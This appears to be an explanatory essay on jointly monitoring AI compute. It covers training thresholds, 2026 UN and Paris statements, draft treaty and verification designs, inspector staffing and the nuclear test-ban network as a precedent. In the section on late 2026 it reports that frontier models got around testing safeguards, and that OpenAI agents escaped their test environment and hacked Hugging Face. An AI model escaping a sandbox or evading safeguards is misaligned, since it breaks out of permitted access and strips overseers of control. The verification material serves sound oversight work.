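# Shared monitoring of AI compute and the risk of under-resourcing

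## What it means to monitor AI compute jointly

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Most of it consists of specialised chips in large data centres. Several governments and researchers have proposed that states jointly monitor the biggest stocks of these chips through a body they would all fund and govern, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with nuclear material. No such body exists for AI. If states create one, they may provide too little money for a body of the size they announced, as governments have done with older monitoring bodies.

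### Chips, data centres and thresholds

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and others design their own. A data centre is a building that holds thousands of these chips in racks, with the power supply, cooling and high-speed cabling they need to work as one machine.

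Training is the stage that needs the most chips in one place. An AI model is, physically, a file of numbers that researchers call parameters. Training begins with more or less random parameters and adjusts them, over and over, as the model works through an enormous quantity of text. Researchers estimate the arithmetic this takes with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the software uses about four more to work out how to correct the error. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

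Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do at most about 10^15 such operations a second, and in a real training run it reaches perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 of them. Newer chips are several times faster, but the company would still need thousands. Because the chips must constantly exchange their results, the company has a strong reason to keep them close together. A cluster of 29,000 H100s draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

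A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to a training run. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025 has a threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, whereas nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it has been built and tested. But compute is only a stand-in for danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold that covers the right models today will miss some equally capable ones in a few years.

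Joint monitoring tracks chips rather than models because an outsider can hope to count chips, even though they can be hidden. Each chip comes from one of a handful of advanced factories, most of them in Taiwan, has a serial number, and has to be bought, shipped and supplied with electricity. A large stock of chips also gives off heat that the owner has to get rid of. A finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in minutes at almost no cost. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, and nobody can hope to count the copies.

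The number of chips in a building puts an upper bound on what the owner could train there. It doesn't show what the owner actually trained, because the same chip can train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Finding that out requires someone to examine the machines or their records, which greatly affects what a monitor would cost.

### What a joint body would do

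A joint monitoring body is an organisation that several states fund and govern together to collect and check information on compliance. States already watch each other with their own tools, such as satellites and intelligence services, which arms control specialists call national technical means. But few states have good ones, and those that do rarely share the raw evidence. A shared body would give all its members findings that no single rival had produced.

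It's more useful to think of monitoring as three activities, since a body can do any one of them without the others. People who propose such a body often treat them as one.

One part of joint monitoring is collecting declarations. States or companies report how many chips they have, where the chips are, and which training runs went over the compute threshold. This takes a small office, a form that everyone fills in the same way, and a database with very good security.

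Verification means checking whether the declarations are true. Staff compare them with evidence the declarer doesn't control, such as what they see on a site visit, readings from an instrument on the machines, the chip maker's sales records or a satellite image. This work takes nearly all the inspectors, equipment and travel.

The body also convenes its members to decide what to do when a declaration conflicts with the evidence or someone exceeds an agreed limit. Convening them costs little money, but it requires rules that states have accepted in advance about who may call a meeting, how quickly, and on what evidence.

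An organisation short of cash will find it easiest to keep its database and meetings and postpone verification. Without verification, the database holds only what each member chose to tell the others.

### Capacity on paper and money in the bank

The announced capacity of a monitoring body is what has been promised in a treaty, mandate or pledge, such as a number of stations, inspectors or dollars. Its functioning capacity is what it can deliver today, such as inspections carried out or stations sending usable data. The capacity gap is the difference between the two. A similar difference exists between an approved budget, which members have decided to pay, and cash received, which they have already paid.

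A hypothetical example shows how a funding shortfall reduces monitoring. Suppose forty states found a Compute Monitoring Agency under a treaty that requires its inspectors to visit each of 200 large data centres once a year. The members approve a budget of €80 million, with €40 million for salaries, offices and software and €40 million for the visits, at €200,000 each. By autumn, only €52 million has come in. The agency can't stop paying its staff, so it covers the salaries, offices and software first. The remaining €12 million pays for 60 of the 200 visits.

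The announced capacity is 200 inspections and the functioning capacity is 60, which leaves a gap of 140. A 35% shortfall in cash cuts inspections by 70% because fixed costs are paid first and the whole shortfall comes out of the money for visits. If the missing €28 million arrives in the last week of December, the year's accounts will show no shortfall, but 140 data centres will still have gone without a visit.

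The agency in this example could have three sources of income. Assessed contributions are the shares that member states are obliged to pay, on an agreed scale. The United Nations bases its scale mainly on national income, with a ceiling of 22% for the largest payer, the United States. Assessed contributions that are due but unpaid are called arrears, and the €28 million in the example would be arrears until December. Voluntary contributions are money or equipment that a donor chooses to give. Donors often earmark them for a specific purpose, so a government might pay only for a laboratory. Fees come from those who use the system or are subject to it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets most of its income from people applying for patents and trademarks, and a compute monitor could in principle charge data centre operators or chip makers in the same way.

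### Where matters stood in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement by a group of governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, warns that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds.

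Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed on the first day, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The count was 21 when the Dutch government published the statement on 22 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the same six non-signatories.

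Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The IAEA comparison greatly overstates what the statement contains. The statement binds nobody, founds no agency and fixes no thresholds, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not use the words "compute" or "chips". The thresholds it refers to concern capability, which has to be measured by testing models, so a body based on the statement might never count chips. Still, the statement names two of the three functions, verification and convening, and common standards would be a first step towards declarations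 that states could compare.

On 23 September, two days after the launch, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. France, which held the Council's presidency in September, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter for the Council.

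The heads of the companies asked for more oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed measures including evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control" over advanced AI, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Kratsios argued that AI laws should come from legislators who answer to their own voters, with each country regulating for its own people. In Kratsios's view, fast progress does not justify a pause or new global structures, because the United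 States, as the leader, is already keeping the frontier safe. Kratsios also argued that governments don't know enough to govern AI jointly. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios said, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios therefore wanted international bodies to stick to sharing good practice while each country builds its own expertise.

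The point about understanding is a serious objection to a global body that would license models or decide which are safe. It has less force against a body that counts chips and checks declarations, because that work doesn't require a theory of how models behave. The point about sovereignty is harder to answer. Verification means a state must let foreigners look inside facilities on its soil, and the country with the most advanced facilities has the most to expose and a lead to protect. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (2026), in *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США*. The American alternative can't supply information about rivals, because sharing good practice doesn't reveal what another country is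 training.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. Fu wanted states to form a global governance system based on consensus as soon as possible, with technical standards, better regulation and emergency response. But much of the speech was about access. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A state can call for governance in general and still refuse any particular inspection, and a system that runs on consensus usually lets each large member block what it dislikes, so the speech does not amount to an offer to open Chinese data centres.

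Britain was most concerned with how much governments can see of what AI companies are doing. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that states could not hand the duty of protecting their people to private companies. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miliband asks for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough visibility for governments to assess the companies' work, and stronger defences in case testing fails. Britain wants a single set of global principles and standards, which it hopes to advance when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Such standards would fall well short of an inspectorate, though they would have to be in place before one could be set up.

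France went further, with its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, saying that AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN framework, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France's absence from the September statement evidently did not mean it opposed the idea. In the same report, Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls and wanted governments to run any international dialogue by consensus.

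The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council can't create a monitor against American wishes. Willing states could still found one by treaty among themselves. The problem would be coverage, meaning the share of AI compute that the body actually monitors. The United States and China together host most of the world's AI compute, so a monitor that included neither country could be fully funded and perfectly run and still have little to inspect.

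The two countries have shown more interest in dealing with each other directly. Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Agreeing to tell each other about accidents may be valuable, but it is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to count each other's chips.

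The most recent step came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together from Paris. Nine states signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Three of the six powers missing from the September statement signed this declaration. The United States, China and India did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to *KI-Risiken* on the Swiss site cash.ch.

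The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) makes firmer commitments on testing than on institutions. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Verification was one of the areas where they wanted "tangible and immediate results". They were much more cautious than the September group about a joint body. In the passage on reporting incidents, they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Compute is again absent, and neither the September statement nor the Paris declaration contains a budget or names a funder.

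## What an international inspectorate for AI chips would have to do

The governments that signed the September statement and the Paris declaration did not specify what a joint body would do from day to day. Researchers have been much more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed plan, a full draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could well lead to human extinction if companies build it with today's methods.

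The treaty would halt the development of such AI, for decades if necessary. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about three times that much compute. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The plan is still worth examining closely because a much milder treaty would need most of the same machinery. Any rule about training runs requires someone to find out where the chips are and what they are being used for.

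### Who would be in charge, and who would pay

The inspectorate in the draft is called the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council oversees it, with the United States and China as its first two members. The Council appoints the body's director-general for four years, sets policy and adopts the budget. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto any decision the technical body takes. Other states can join the treaty, but they have no vote unless the Council admits them as members.

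Scher and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. The two countries lead in AI, so no agreement works unless both are satisfied, and a small council can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the director-general could lower a compute threshold immediately, and the change would hold for thirty days before the Council had to approve it.

The technical body has seven divisions. One tracks chips and watches the factories that make them, and another checks how owners use the chips. A third receives declarations, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. The remaining divisions police banned research, test models, and handle administration and law.

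The article covers funding in one sentence, which requires Council members to pay assessed contributions on a scale that the Council sets. It gives no headcount or budget figure, and it includes neither a reserve nor a penalty for late payment. This is a serious weakness in an otherwise careful text. Two states would pay for everything, whereas the UN caps its largest payer's share. If they split the bill equally, a late payment by one would hold up half the body's income. And because the budget needs consensus, either state could deprive the inspectorate of funds without breaking any rule, by declining to approve a budget.

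### Finding the chips and registering them

The draft covers any group of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. It derives that number from the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By its estimate, 16 H100s running at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision mode would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A smaller group could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily, but would need more than two years to cross the upper one at the same rate of use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft leaves out nearly all private individuals but still covers many universities and small companies.

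Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips. A big data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared building and use it remotely. The state would then send the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

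Two provisions in the draft would do a lot to hold down costs. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours, and it allows the technical body to order a state to move its chips to fewer sites.

National authorities do most of the searching. They require owners to report, go through the sales records of chip and server makers, and visit suspicious buildings. The international staff then check whether a state has done this honestly. For clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, they can use satellite images, because such sites have large electrical substations and give off a lot of heat. Electricity records also help, and the paper suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to confirm that it really is a smelter. For smaller clusters, staff rely more on paperwork, interviews and whistleblowers. According to the paper, clusters of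 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, it is uncertain whether clusters of 1,000 are, and clusters below 100 are likely to be very difficult to find.

Under the proposal's own timetable, authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take until the second year. That doesn't fit the 120 days in the treaty text, so the unsigned draft already has a gap between announced and functioning capacity. The gap is smaller than it looks because a few very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips. The inspectorate could therefore cover most chips within weeks while still missing most clusters.

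New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could hardly join as an ordinary member, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues propose copying that arrangement.

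### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips is easier for inspectors than determining what the chips are computing, because someone standing next to a running server learns almost nothing about its workload.

MIRI's draft requires continuous verification at every declared site and leaves the choice of methods to the technical body. The options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun work that the owner has declared and check whether the results match. Another option is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data. Training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does, so chips with slow connections can still run an existing model but are of little use for training a new one.

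For a training run between the two thresholds, the developer hands over its code, gives supervised access to its data and estimates the total computation. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve the run in writing.

If the technical body can't get enough assurance about a site, the owner must switch the chips off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. This rule is sound in principle because any doubt leads to caution, but an underfunded inspectorate would find it hard to apply. With too few staff to check a site properly, the director-general would have to idle equipment worth billions of dollars or accept weaker checks, and everyone who owned or used the equipment would be asking for weaker checks.

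*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sets out a design that relies far more on machines. It came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, in July 2025, a few months before the MIRI draft. The report deliberately assumes a worst case in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms improve fast, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty has to cover that work too.

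Their scheme needs special hardware in each data centre and one further data centre that all sides trust. It works in four steps:

1. As a data centre runs, the hardware produces a short string of characters for each piece of data involved, including code and model parameters. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing about the data, but it matches only that data.
2. The owner later sends the data itself, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. Both sides have built this facility together and guard it together, and neither can read what is inside.
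3. Machines there check that the data matches the earlier strings, so the owner can't substitute something more innocent.
4. The other side's tests run on the data, and only the result comes out.

There are two ways to produce the strings. Some recent AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which runs code in a sealed area and lets outsiders confirm what ran. Alternatively, engineers could attach new devices to the network cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside the chip would take several years to reach enough machines. They conclude that states can't verify rules about data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could organise human inspectors quickly, but that inspectors are too unreliable,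 and too much of a security problem, for an agreement to rely on them alone.

A third design tries to avoid depending on any one method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with four things a state would want to know about a rival. Did the declared training run produce the declared model? Does the model meet the agreed rules? Can the rival account for all the work done in its known data centres? Does it have any hidden data centres?

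The proposal has six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use equipment attached from outside, such as network taps and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. A state could use any one layer, if fully built, to answer all four questions, so it could rely on the others if one failed. But this redundancy means someone has to build and staff several systems where one might have been enough.

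The difference between the MIRI and six-layer designs that matters most for cost is the size of the smallest cluster they cover. The six-layer design, by Baker and colleagues, covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, whereas the MIRI draft starts at 16 chips. The six-layer design might require a few hundred sites. The MIRI draft covers so many small clusters that it is workable only if states actually move them into shared buildings.

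The tasks in these designs use up quite different resources:

| Task | What it consumes |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping the register | A secure database, data analysts, sales records from chip and server makers |
| Looking for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity data, image analysts, interviewers, a protected channel for whistleblowers |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Travelling inspectors, seals, cameras |
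| Following new chips | Inspectors at factories, serial-number records, escorts for shipments |
| Checking use | Resident inspectors or sensors, network devices, engineers who can read training code |
| Rerunning work and testing models | A secure laboratory or neutral data centre with its own AI chips, and specialists to run it |
| Visiting a suspected site at short notice | A standby team, interpreters, travel money that is available at once |

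The secure laboratory is the hardest of these to fund in instalments because it needs a large sum before it produces anything and its chips will be out of date within a few years.

### How many inspectors?

The MIRI draft doesn't give a staffing figure, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. The estimate below is illustrative, and none of its inputs come from a real agency.

Suppose inspectors visit each of 500 declared sites four times a year, and each visit takes 12 person-days, for example four people for three days. That makes 500 × 4 × 12 = 24,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 120 days a year in the field and the rest on travel, reports, training and leave, the inspectorate needs 24,000 ÷ 120 = 200 inspectors.

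Five hundred sites is a plausible number for an international agency to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

If the number of sites doubles, so does the number of inspectors. Continuous checking, which the MIRI draft requires, makes a much bigger difference. The draft cites the American nuclear regulator as a precedent, since it keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The table assumes that resident inspectors work 220 days a year, because they don't have to travel.

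| Arrangement | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 sites, four visits a year | 24,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 sites, four visits a year | 48,000 | 400 |
| 500 sites, two resident inspectors each, day shift only | 220,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 sites, two inspectors present day and night | 1,095,000 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000 sites, two inspectors present day and night | 2,190,000 | about 10,000 |

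Replacing quarterly visits with a permanent human presence would take 25 times as many staff. It's hard to imagine governments paying for that, so continuous monitoring would in practice have to rely on instruments. Suppose cameras and power meters at every site send their readings to headquarters, one analyst can keep up with five sites, and inspectors visit twice a year instead of four times. The body would then need 100 inspectors and 100 analysts, the same total of 200 people as before, plus the equipment. In return, it would get readings all year round. This works only if analysts can use the readings to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, which is still a research problem.

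The first inventories would be harder to staff than routine inspections. If the first inventory of a site takes three times as long as an ordinary visit, 500 sites need 18,000 person-days. The draft allows 120 days to inventory every site, and an inspector can spend about 40 of those days in the field. The body would therefore need around 450 inspectors immediately, more than twice its permanent staff, at the point when it had trained the fewest. States would have to recruit and pay them before the treaty took effect.

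Visits to suspected sites would require relatively few additional inspectors. The draft allows up to 20 of these challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the United States and China both received the maximum, and each inspection took ten people five days, the visits would take 2,000 person-days a year, or about 17 more inspectors. The main expense is keeping a team on standby, since the host state has to open the site within 24 hours.

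These figures also assume that the list of sites stays the same, and it probably won't. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep watching everything that could produce a certain kind of model, a body that starts by monitoring clusters of 9,000 chips would have to lower its threshold to 3,000 after one year and 1,000 after two. There are many more clusters of 1,000 chips than of 9,000. Scher and colleagues would deal with this by banning research into better training methods, which is why their proposed technical body has a division for policing research. Under a milder treaty without such a ban, members would have to choose between hiring more inspectors every year and letting the rule cover a shrinking share of the clusters that could produce such models.

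### Which tools are ready

Some of the tools already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras and seals every day, and anyone can buy satellite images. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could be set up now, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Companies are also starting to check where chips are. Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Fleet Intelligence, a system that confirms a chip's identity and location, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The system covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, a number that one of the largest data centres can hold. Nvidia built it to enforce American export rules, so it helps establish where a chip is but doesn't show what anyone trained on it.

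Tools that can show this are much further behind. The best recent overview is *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, held by two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The state of each method was roughly as follows.

Confidential computing is on the market, but users have to trust the company that made the chip, the hardware needs better physical protection, and current versions don't suit the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing its contents. Generating them has always taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, although researchers have narrowed the gap a lot in two years.

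A different problem with rerunning work is that the same model can give slightly different results for the same question. A Harvard researcher presented a prototype that copes with this. Work on power sensors had only just begun. Sensors give a rough picture of what a data centre is doing, which may be an advantage for rival states because there is less information to steal.

Most of this work concerns models that are already in use. Proving which model is answering a customer is within reach of current methods, and companies have their own reasons to want such proof. A treaty with a compute threshold would require proof of how much computation went into training a model, which was on the workshop's list of future research. A compute monitor is therefore further off than progress in the field as a whole suggests.

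Six months later, David (in Somerville) (2026) concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post of 1 December on the forum LessWrong, that the tools still weren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The author admits to not being an expert, but the conclusion fits both the workshop summary and MIRI's rule that owners must switch off what inspectors can't verify. On this view, better tools would allow the data centres to start up again.

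### Who pays for the research

Far less money has gone into these tools than the job requires. One of the larger sources is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, expected to award between $2 million and $10 million in total. At 2025 prices, $10 million would buy about 320 H100s. Longview wanted prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, tamper-resistant casings that fit existing Nvidia chips, and teams who would try to break both.

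The workshop summary mentions several smaller efforts. The organisers offered quick research grants, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for new organisations. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, promised $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding funding and a team.

Investors have put in some money too. Lucid Computing, a company of fifteen people, closed a first funding round of $13 million on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Lucid sells proof of where an AI model runs to customers who have, for example, promised to keep their data inside the European Union. A treaty monitor could use some of the same technology. But no customer is asking for proof that a rival power has stayed below a compute threshold, so the market can't be relied on to produce that part.

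The field has very few people as well as very little money. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a report for TIME, describes a small group of engineers. About 40 people came to a workshop on treaty verification initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, according to Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The Oxford Martin report said that states could verify data centre rules after five years of serious effort. This evidence suggests that effort has hardly begun, so it would be a mistake to count the five years from the report's publication in July 2025.

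### Assurance costs secrets

Even perfect tools would leave a political problem, which Mark Daley described in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy. Daley began with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty and spying to tolerate, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

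Daley imagines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China tell each other in advance about every training run above a certain size, and a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, the secretariat may want to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. Anyone with that information can also work out how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

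How much inspectors learn beyond what they need to check depends on the technology. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so a satellite can watch it without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. An AI data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses, and seeing it from outside doesn't show what it is being used for.

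Daley proposes designing a monitor so that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what the monitor collected and kept. He calls this filterability. The neutral data centre in the Oxford Martin report is an attempt at it, since only the test result comes out. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether anything like this can hold up against a determined state. He also warns that while better AI can help analysts spot violations, it can also help them extract secrets from dull-looking compliance records, including records they stored years earlier.

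Monitoring whose output can be filtered needs expensive special-purpose equipment. The cheaper alternative is to send a person with a notebook and wide access, which is what security services fear most. A funding shortfall could therefore reduce the number of checks and make each remaining check harder for the host state to accept.

The MIRI draft partly addresses this by barring inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a site, and by allowing military facilities to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. That makes sense between those two countries. India, France or the United Arab Emirates, however, would be opening their data centres to both countries' intelligence services without having a vote on the Council.

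### What national agencies could do instead

Some of these tasks don't need a joint body. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the INF and START treaties without creating an international inspectorate; each side checked the other with satellites and its own inspectors. American and Chinese agencies already watch each other's industry, and Scher and colleagues think these agencies probably know where the large data centres are. The MIRI draft therefore has both countries run their own verification in parallel with the technical body. According to the draft, building a full intelligence service inside an international organisation would be unprecedented and unnecessary, because every state that fears a secret AI project has reason enough to look for one.

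The case for leaving the search for large hidden sites to individual states is convincing. It would save the joint body a large expense, and the states that took over the work already have satellites in orbit.

It is much less convincing on the question of what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues think that states acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investment in chips and power plants, and can catch false declarations. But they can't reliably see the computations themselves without the other side's cooperation. The INF and START inspectors had that cooperation, under treaties that spelled out what they could look at.

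Even when a state shares its intelligence, other states have trouble verifying it, which Baker and colleagues list as a drawback of the intelligence layer. If Washington announced that it had found a secret Chinese cluster, Norway or Brazil would have little evidence beyond Washington's word. A smaller state could buy commercial satellite images and hire a few analysts, but that would help mainly with the largest sites.

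Such accusations are usually settled by sending inspectors. The MIRI draft is flawed here because a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block a visit to their own territory. Those two countries have the most chips, and the other parties would most want to inspect them.

A joint body could reasonably leave satellite imaging and much of the investigative work to its richer members, as long as it kept enough analysts and a secure enough office to assess the information they provided. This would save it money on images and investigators, but it would not reduce the 24,000 person-days estimated above, which would all be spent on sites that states have already declared.

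## The nuclear test ban's monitoring network, still incomplete after thirty years

Keeping inspectors at every data centre day and night would take thousands of people, so a compute monitor would have to rely heavily on instruments. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already works this way. It uses a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System, to watch for violations of the 1996 treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The network detected all six of the tests that North Korea has announced. But it is still unfinished after thirty years, and the CTBTO has to replace old stations while it waits to build the last new ones.

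### From an explosion to a report

Three of the network's four technologies detect the energy an explosion releases. Seismic stations measure tremors in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the ocean, and infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for humans to hear. A big mine blast can produce similar signals, so these signals don't prove that an explosion was nuclear.

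Radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. They draw air through a filter and measure any radioactive particles it catches. Half of them are also supposed to have a detector for radioactive xenon. Xenon is a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything, so after an underground test it can seep out through cracks in the rock that traps nearly everything else.

The treaty lists 321 stations: 170 seismic, 80 radionuclide, 60 infrasound and 11 hydroacoustic. It also lists 16 laboratories that can examine a suspicious filter more closely. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 89 countries host these facilities, and the data goes through five steps:

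1. A station records its readings and sends them to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, cellular and land links. The 50 primary seismic stations send data all the time. The 120 auxiliary ones, which help to pin down a location, send it only on request.
2. Software at the International Data Centre looks for signals at different stations that could have come from one event, and works out where and when it happened. In 2025 the members' technical experts approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, for this first pass.
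3. Analysts correct the software's results and issue a reviewed list of events. If a filter has caught something suspicious, they can use weather models to work out where the air came from.
4. The data centre sends both the raw data and the analysts' results to member states.
5. Each state decides for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

The CTBTO itself accuses nobody. About 2,000 people in 153 states had access to its data in 2025, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). A country without spy satellites can therefore examine the evidence itself instead of relying on the United States or Russia to say what happened.

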